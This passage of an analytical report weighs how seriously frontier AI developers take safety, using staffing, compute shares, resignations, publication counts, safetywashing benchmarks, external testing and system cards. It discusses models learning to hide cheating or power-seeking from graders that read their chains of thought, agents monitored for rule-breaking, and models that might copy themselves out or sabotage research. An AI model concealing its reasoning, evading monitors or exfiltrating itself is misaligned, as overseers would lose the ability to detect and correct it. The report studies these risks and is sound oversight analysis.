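The narrower tally also had problems. One reader was surprised by how few researchers it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its compiler replied that he had worked partly from the labs' research agendas and publications, and conceded that he could be underestimating teams at fast-growing companies. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said the tally listed 10 people at his centre when the true figure was nearer 18. He also objected that it in effect counted people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, and so left out many who do the same work under another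 name.

These errors are too large to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by the counts, but the counts do suggest that each had between a few dozen and a few hundred safety staff. xAI is easier to judge, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, which fits Mentat's count of two or three. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the Institute's survey, which included questions about their safety teams. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not, so outsiders know even less about the safety staff at those four.

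Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of safety work, because AI systems are doing more of that work. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Automatic monitors check every action before an agent carries it out. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. A few people with plenty of computing power can now check far more than a large team could by hand, but they depend heavily on automated systems to pick the right cases for them to review.

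### Computing power for safety

Safety researchers use computing power to train experimental models, run the same test thousands of times and have one model monitor another. Developers can't quickly buy more because they have to book much of their capacity years in advance, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. In the short run, any capacity that goes to safety has to come from training or from serving paying customers. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue.

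Anthropic acknowledged in a draft of its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company called the returns on its safety investments unclear and did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research.

OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power in 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on aligning AI systems much more capable than people, and promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured. The commitment looked expensive, and unlike most promises about safety it included a number. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Sutskever and Leike had left. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed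 that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

Leike didn't say what share the team had received, so his statement suggests that OpenAI fell short but doesn't show by how much. The promised 20% also applied only to computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If its supply later grew fivefold, that amount would be only 4% of the new total. Outsiders could have held OpenAI to the promise only if it had published how much computing power the team was using.

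In August 2026 OpenAI gave another 20% figure, this time for safety monitoring. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Monitoring therefore takes about a sixth of the new total. That is a real sacrifice for a company short of chips, but monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour in today's models, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to find out how to align future ones.

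Anthropic now publishes the share of its research and development computing power that goes to safety. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by the company, lists computing power among three things that Anthropic thinks the public should be able to track. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it classed work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish a comparable figure.

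News outlets disagree about what a second number in the post, 12%, measures. The Indian Express and Mint give it as safety's share of the computing power used for research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes it to be the share of research computing power used by AI-driven work for any purpose. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the whole range of 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring". The 6% is therefore the safer figure to use.

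Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable to OpenAI's promised 20% because it is a share of the computing power used for research and development, which excludes the chips that answer customers' questions. If, hypothetically, half of Anthropic's computing power went to research and development, safety would get about 3% of the total. That share may suggest that safety is a low priority, but at the spending rate of early 2026 it would still be about $270 million in six months, more than most small developers could spend on everything.

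Anthropic also chose the week and decided what counted as safety. A big training run could have pushed the share well below its usual level, or a gap between runs could have pushed it above. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators from several organisations, who will monitor such metrics with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If they confirm the figure over many months, that will be much better evidence than a figure from a single week.

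More computing power isn't always better. Some safety questions need a good idea more than a large experiment, and a team that couldn't use 20% of a lab's computing power would waste it. It is more worrying when a team has experiments ready and no chips to run them on, which sounds a lot like what Leike complained about.

### Closing a team or spreading it out

A safety team with enough people and chips may still be unable to change what the company does. Its influence depends partly on formal powers, such as the right to veto a release, but the team also needs a budget, a leader the chief executive listens to and some protection from being reassigned whenever a product is late.

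A company can close a safety team and continue its work by moving the researchers into the groups that train models. There they hear about problems earlier, can fix them directly, and are harder to ignore than a separate team. Anthropic makes roughly this case when it says that safety isn't "siloed". But a researcher in a product group usually answers to a manager with a launch date, and the company may have nobody left whose main job is to argue for delay.

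What happens to safety staff and their work is a better guide to how seriously a developer takes safety than its organisation chart. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, both leaders left, and one of them had complained about resources, which is hard to explain as a simple reorganisation. These facts aren't independent, though, because a single falling-out between the team and OpenAI's management could have produced all of them.

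### What resignations show

Safety researchers and other staff have continued to leave Anthropic and OpenAI in protest. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a farewell note that he had repeatedly seen how hard people there found it to "truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI at around the same time because the company was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, where people confide worries about their health and relationships. OpenAI said it would label advertisements clearly and keep conversations private from advertisers, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* Mint notes that Hitzig had also warned that OpenAI was optimising its models for engagement over users' welfare, which labelling advertisements wouldn't address.

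Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September got far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said, however, that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

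Coxon worked on pre-training, not on safety. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He complained that the safety work at both companies was inadequate under such competitive pressure, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not call it fake. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

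Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, as quoted by Stanciuc. His candour suggests that Anthropic is open, but what he said also makes 6% of research computing power look low. Anthropic's defenders would say that a company that slowed down alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals, though Coxon argued that researchers at every lab tell themselves this.

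Within days, Amodei and Altman both called for slower development. Amodei wanted government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, while Altman argued that companies could pace themselves safely, according to Ghaffary.

Developers that hire many worried people will also lose more of them, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how seriously a developer takes safety. If 5% of safety staff leave in protest each year, a developer with 200 would lose ten, while one with three would usually lose none despite doing far less about safety. People who resign also encourage others to resign. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that several former AI employees spoke about their own departures after Coxon left. In October Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where he had been helping Google DeepMind develop chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he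 thought AI was already progressing too fast. Several resignations in one autumn are therefore weaker evidence against a developer than the same number spread over several years.

Outsiders also hear more from people who leave than from people who stay. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi argues that cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current employees from talking about the risks, especially at Anthropic. The pressure doesn't silence everyone, since two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. But outsiders know little about employees who share his worries and stay because they think they can do more good inside, or about employees who think he is wrong.

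People also leave jobs for many reasons, and City AM notes that departing researchers have not always cited ethics alone. A resignation is more informative if the person saw the relevant decisions and makes a specific claim that the company could refute. Leike's complaint meets both conditions, since he ran the team and OpenAI had records of the team's computing use. Hitzig's objection to advertising was also specific, but it concerned users' welfare rather than catastrophe. Sharma was in a good position to know, but the remark quoted above doesn't identify any decision that Anthropic got wrong. Coxon's criticism applies to the whole industry, so it gives little reason to prefer one of the two companies to the other.

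The threat of resigning can also give safety staff power beyond their formal roles. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. The threat works only while researchers are hard to replace. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If that share keeps rising, Anthropic will lose less when a researcher resigns.

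## Published safety research

Headcount and computing power measure what a developer puts into safety research. Papers, technical reports and blog posts are the part of the results that outsiders can read and count without the developer's help. But the count depends heavily on which documents the person counting considers to be about safety and which company they credit for each one.

### How much each developer publishes

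The Future of Life Institute counts research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm, either from misuse or from models that pursue unintended goals. It leaves out system cards, work on capabilities and papers on hallucinations (false model output that looks factual). Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list, which ran to July 2025, for AI Lab Watch, a project that evaluates AI companies. The Institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese developers.

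| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic has published the most safety papers overall, but Google DeepMind published the most in 2023 and OpenAI in 2024, so their ranking changes from year to year. The gap between these three and all other developers is much larger than the gaps among them. Despite its wealth, Meta has published nine safety papers in more than three years.

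A developer with a zero may still do safety work. Z.ai told the Institute that it has at least ten full-time technical staff in a safety centre working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's refusals. Much of that work wouldn't qualify for a list about extreme risks even if Z.ai published it.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimated the share of publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that were about safety. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google model, used each title to estimate the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted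 a curve for each company to show how the share had changed over time.

Anthropic's share fell markedly, while OpenAI's rose. Google DeepMind's share was lower and seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that people judging it and OpenAI afresh by their output might rank them equally.

The Institute's figures make that conclusion look too strong, since Anthropic's safety papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. Both results can be right, because safety's share of posts falls if a company adds other posts faster than safety research. Finke acknowledged that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal. Finke's readers pointed out that the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a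 lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share but doesn't show how the company divides its work on Gemini.

Using a broader definition of safety, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers about generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, about one in eight, as safety or reliability research. The papers came from leading universities as well as five companies, so one in eight isn't the companies' own share.

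### Which problems the papers addressed

Developers that publish equally often can work on very different problems. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers by topic. The papers dated from January 2022 to July 2024, and each appeared on the website of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or had a first author who worked at one of those companies.

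| Topic | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where answers are hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
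| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce models' attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make models worse at specific dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple models that deceive or misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
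| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage that a misaligned model could do | 0 |

More than 60% of the papers were about human feedback or interpretability. Delaney and colleagues also asked how each topic could help companies improve their reputation, comply with regulation and make more useful products. They expected companies to keep neglecting three topics. The first is deliberately deceptive models, because publicising one may alarm the public and give future plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of the danger. The second is bad interactions between several companies' systems, because nobody knows whom to blame and so no company has much reason to prevent them. The third is safety by design, which takes a long time and might mean abandoning current methods of building AI.

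Some of the paper counts were low because of the study's method. Google DeepMind had published work on interactions between AI systems, but the search missed it because the titles lacked the right keywords or the first author worked elsewhere. Faulty code also left relevant papers out of the study's first version, which Delaney and colleagues had to correct.

The gaps have narrowed since 2024, at least for control and model organisms. According to the Future of Life Institute, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now mentor outside researchers on both subjects. OpenAI also has a practical control system, in which one model reads the reasoning and actions of the company's internal coding agents and raises an alarm if they seem to break the rules. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take up work on control if outsiders showed it was promising.

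### When safety scores track capability

Counting papers gives a small follow-up the same weight as a year's work by twenty people. A company can also raise its count by splitting one project into three papers, or by labelling work as safety research that it would have done for its products anyway. Training on human feedback, the biggest topic in the 2024 study, serves both safety and product development.

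Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. "Safetywashing" means passing off improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
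2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, using a technique called principal component analysis. If *B<sub>ij</sub>* is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that benchmark's weight, the model's capabilities score is the sum of *w<sub>j</sub>B<sub>ij</sub>* over all the benchmarks. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between models.
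3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The result is 100% if the order is identical, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure probably measures much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with scores arranged so that higher always means safer.

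| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
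| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked capability, so a developer could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model. More capable models also gave more sycophantic answers and answered more questions about weapons correctly, so greater capability can improve a model's results on some safety tests while making it more dangerous in other ways.

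The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Researchers often use the Brier score, on which lower is better, to measure this. If a model always claims confidence *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time, its Brier score is

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 80% confidence is less well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.10. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

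Developers do make this mistake. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported its results on one part of a bias test as a safety metric, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

The study doesn't show what caused the correlation. Companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce some of it. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier and left out areas without established benchmarks, such as research on making models' inner workings transparent. They argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves. A safety property that improves with capability is still worth having, since a model that repeats fewer medical myths will mislead fewer people.

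The result means that the "safety" label is an unreliable guide for someone counting papers, though it doesn't mean that half of all safety papers are really about capability. A method has a better claim to be safety research if it makes the same model safer without also making it more capable.

### What developers keep private

Developers' choices about what to publish also distort how much of their research appears to be about safety. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities. It publishes 15 of the safety projects but only 10 of the others, because the rest would help competitors. Safety then makes up 60% of its publications but only 20% of its work. One of Finke's critics similarly argued that frontier labs rarely publish the methods that make their best models more capable, so readers can't tell from public documents what fraction of the work on those models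 is about safety.

Developers also keep some safety work private. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing research on resisting attacks may help attackers, and that a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful is worth hiding from competitors. Some researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that they had more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, though this account is second-hand. A developer that publishes nothing, such as SSI, could be doing excellent research or very little.

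A developer could publish the experiments in which its safeguards worked and withhold those in which they failed, and readers of the published papers would have no way to tell.

### Publishing an embarrassing result

Publishing embarrassing findings is better evidence that a developer takes safety seriously than publishing often, because a developer that cared only about its image would keep such findings to itself. OpenAI published such findings in a 2026 report about chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Researchers read this text for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a grader (often another model) scores what the model produces. If the grader can see the chain of thought and marks down any mention of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

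OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had accidentally seen models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the company built a system to detect the error and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a released model, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI reported that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. By the company's own measure, the models' reasoning also remained about as easy to monitor. OpenAI retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, to check this.

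Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. But a rare effect could have escaped notice. If the model admitted to wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the model might have stopped admitting it without any change in OpenAI's overall measure. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

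OpenAI also withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, although a reader would need that figure to judge whether a weak effect could have added up. It answered the reviewer's other main questions by editing the report, but the reviewer thought the revised report wouldn't convince someone who suspected OpenAI of selecting reassuring evidence.

Anthropic had earlier disclosed a larger instance of the same mistake. It exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring process while training Claude Mythos Preview, and the error also affected two earlier models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research credited the company for reporting this but criticised it for letting such errors recur. Redwood estimated that one person could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks.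 In Anthropic's defence, Redwood added that the company didn't rely much on reading chains of thought when it assessed risk.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the error. OpenAI's later report showed that this praise was at least partly undeserved. Outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise, so the report is fairly good evidence of OpenAI's candour, although Anthropic's earlier admission had made the subject less embarrassing. Both disclosures are also evidence of carelessness in training, which a developer's candour does not cancel out.

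### Helping other researchers and changing products

Published code and data let other researchers check a result and build on it. In April 2026 OpenAI released evaluation datasets and code from its work on monitoring chains of thought. Even people who doubt the company's conclusions can use such releases to test other models.

Some research also needs access to the model itself. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral give researchers extensive access by releasing model weights, and DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training, as the Future of Life Institute notes. These companies may have done so for commercial reasons, so the benefit to researchers is weak evidence of their motives.

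The Institute found no dedicated grants for outside safety research at any of the four, or at Meta or xAI. Meta did give outside testers several versions of its Muse Spark model before release. Google DeepMind has a fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year, and recipients may also get access to its models and research infrastructure. Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers for four months at a time, and usually gives approved safety researchers $1,000 in credit to use its models. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credit and has committed $7.5 million to an alignment fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up.

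These sums are small for such rich companies. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $7.5 million every two hours, so it could give that amount without any real sacrifice. The money may still matter a lot to the people who receive it.

A safety finding is stronger evidence that a developer takes safety seriously when the developer acts on it. After discovering the grading error, OpenAI fixed the faulty parts of its training process. The company says it also already monitors chains of thought to catch misbehaviour in its frontier models and internal agents, and tries not to put strong pressure on the chains of thought directly. Although outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for most of this, and catching models that cheat on their tasks also makes them better products, a company that wanted only publicity would not have needed to do more than publish the paper.

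### The dispute over safety research that advances capabilities

Some critics think that safety research at frontier developers does more harm than good. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some safety research makes models more capable or more useful.
2. A developer with better models earns more and attracts more investment, and its rivals hurry to catch up.
3. Dangerous capabilities therefore arrive sooner, with less time to prepare for them.
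4. The added danger is greater than the danger that the research removes.

There is good evidence that some research has this side effect. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability could help companies design better models, and that tests of dangerous capabilities can give developers a target. But other safety research offers little commercial benefit. Model organisms are too simple for a company to learn much from them about improving its best models, and making a model less inclined to seek power could make it less useful. Control is harder to classify, because it doesn't improve a model but may let a company deploy one it would otherwise have had to hold back.

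The rush that followed ChatGPT shows that a more useful product can speed up competitors. But safety researchers may not have been essential to that, because product teams would probably have found the profitable techniques eventually. A developer that defends its safety research this way can't also cite the same research as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

People disagree most about whether the harm outweighs the benefit. One of Finke's readers argued that none of the companies' safety work could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because activists would find it easier to get the companies shut down. Someone who thinks current methods reduce the risk substantially, or that the companies would survive without safety teams, will reach the opposite conclusion. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefit well enough to settle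 the disagreement.

Developers reply that safety researchers need frontier models, which is clearly true for some questions. Testers can't learn what the most capable model could do for an attacker by studying a much weaker one, and some dangerous tendencies may appear only in more advanced systems. OpenAI's grading error also shows that some problems are very hard to investigate without the company's training records. But Delaney and colleagues think academics can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, and researchers deliberately keep model organisms simple.

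Researchers who need to study a frontier model do not necessarily need to build one. Outside researchers could do more of this work if developers gave them enough access, but Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their deepest access for a small number of trusted testers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both companies have security reasons for this, but a developer that justifies building frontier models by the safety research they make possible has a particularly strong reason to let more outside researchers use them.

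## Testing before release and decisions to hold models back

A few outside groups get unusually deep access to frontier models, mostly in the weeks before release. By then the developer has usually run its own tests and started on safeguards, but it still has to write a system card and decide who may use the model. It can take each of these steps thoroughly or just for appearances.

### The developer's own tests

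The most thorough tests of dangerous capabilities use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute compared the documents that nine developers had published about their flagship models by early June 2026. Anthropic, Meta and xAI described helpful-only tests of their own, and OpenAI gave outside researchers versions with fewer refusals. The documents for DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 described no methods for bringing out dangerous capabilities.

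How a developer counts attempts can greatly change a score. OpenAI reports some hacking tests as "pass@12" from 16 attempts, meaning the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If exactly one of the 16 attempts succeeded, a random 12 would include it three times out of four, so the score would be 75%. Anthropic reports the average success rate of single attempts on a hacking benchmark called Cybench, which for one success in 16 would be about 6%. Pass@12 is a better guide to what an attacker could do with repeated tries, while the single-attempt rate is more useful when a first failure would give the attacker away.

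Developers also differ in how they decide that a result is worrying. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score on five research engineering tasks with an "alert threshold", leaving out two other tasks that need internet access. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't automate the company's research, partly because the official who oversees its safety framework judged so after talking to employees and observing their work. Google DeepMind's method is easier to check, but five tasks can miss a lot. Anthropic's covers more of what researchers do, though it leaves much to the discretion of someone whose employer wants to launch the model.

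The most direct way to find out whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen is a controlled trial, in which one group does laboratory work with the model's help and another does it with only the internet. None of the nine developers reported such a trial for its flagship. Anthropic had run trials with experts for Opus 4.6 but used cheaper tests for Opus 4.7. That may be reasonable if the new model is only slightly more capable than the last one tested in a trial, but this reasoning becomes weaker with each release that goes without a new trial.

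Finally, the developer should test the model it actually sells. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai told the Institute that they had released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. Google DeepMind said that it had made "very minor" changes after testing and hadn't mentioned them in the summary card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. (The published survey repeats Google DeepMind's answer in OpenAI's column, apparently by mistake, so it gives no information about OpenAI.)

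### What outside testers get

Good external testing requires testers who are independent of the developer, have enough access and time to find problems, and are free to publish what they find. Ideally, the testers finish before the developer's own staff start using the model widely. The Institute asked developers about most of these conditions in a survey published in July 2026. Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing. The table gives the other four developers' answers, and a dash means the developer left the question blank.

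| Question | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | Helpful-only model, plus its chains of thought if needed | Model with safety filters off | Helpful-only model | – |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | – | – |
| Limits on queries | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | – |
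| Does the developer keep testers' prompts and the answers? | Testers can ask it not to, where technically feasible | No | – | – |
| Control over publication | OpenAI must approve findings from before release; testers can publish freely about the released model | Google DeepMind writes a summary and has the final say | – | Testers can publish after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also writes its own summary |
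| Testing finished before broad internal deployment? | No, after | – | Yes, before | – |

OpenAI and Meta gave deeper access than Google DeepMind. The filters are separate systems that can block a model's answers. With them switched off, the model may still refuse because of its training.

Two or three weeks is long enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate anything strange that turns up near the end.

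Anthropic did give testers some access, despite the blanks in its answers. It named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester of hacking capabilities and referred the Future of Life Institute to its system cards. According to the card for Opus 4.7, the UK institute tested pre-release versions for hacking and misaligned behaviour, and could read the model's full chains of thought when testing for misaligned behaviour. But Anthropic did not say how long the testers had, how many queries they could make, or whether they finished before employees were using the model widely. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, and it could easily have answered those questions.

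OpenAI's answer on timing is the most worrying in the table. Outsiders may have started testing GPT-5.5 early, but by the time they finished, the model was already in broad use inside the company. OpenAI told the Institute that internal use becomes a risk once a model is very good at hacking. If such a model could also work alone for long periods and was inclined to do so, it might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. One defence is that testers need something close to the final model, while staff find earlier versions useful. That explains the order of events, but the risk remains. Still, OpenAI deserves some credit for answering the question, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic left blank.

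OpenAI also decides which pre-release findings the public sees. In its defence, it cited METR, which had published a review of one of its models and said OpenAI's redactions hadn't changed the conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes only high-level summaries of testers' findings, so readers can't tell whether it has left out anything important.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay outside testers, and both say payment never depends on the results. OpenAI listed three testers with no financial ties to it: METR, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its list did not include Apollo Research, SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, or Irregular, a security company. Paying testers is defensible, because otherwise only those with government or charitable funding could take part, but a tester that hopes for another contract has a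 reason to be lenient.

The same few testers also work for several developers. Apollo tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and METR decided not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity. Three system cards that mention Apollo are therefore not three independent opinions on the quality of its tests. Meta's list of eight outside organisations is less impressive than it looks, because several of them, including the consultancy Deloitte, helped with tasks such as planning biosecurity tests as well as running them.

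None of the nine developers reported that outsiders had checked the accuracy of its own dangerous-capability tests or whether the results supported its conclusions. External testers mostly run additional tests, which can catch dangers the developer missed, but readers still have to trust the developer's account of everything else.

### Safeguards

A developer that finds a dangerous capability needs safeguards that work against people trying to get round them. OpenAI let the UK institute study prototype safeguards for GPT-5.5, including the design of the monitoring system and the reasoning of its models. This is strong practice because an attacker who knows how a defence works is more dangerous than one who has to guess. Two other groups, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, searched for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat a model's refusals across a range of dangerous questions.

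Some developers also pay members of the public to find ways around their models' safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions. xAI's bounty programme excludes model behaviour. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes must sign confidentiality agreements, which may keep a working jailbreak away from attackers but also prevent outsiders from learning how often the safeguards failed.

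Developers with weak safety practices often leave it unclear when a model needs safeguards. The Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a worrying test result to a decision about release. OpenAI has a procedure, but in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. A developer that settles an ambiguity in its own favour at launch may be right about the risk, but readers can't tell whether it would have read the rule the same way if that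 had delayed the launch.

### System cards, full and missing

The most detailed system cards describe the tests, how testers tried to bring out the model's capabilities, and why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The Institute's comparison shows which less familiar risks, beyond hacking and weapons, each developer had assessed.

| Model | Automating AI research | Deception and misalignment | Manipulating people |
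|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate risk |
| Grok 4.1 | No | Two tests | Only together with deception |
| DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No |

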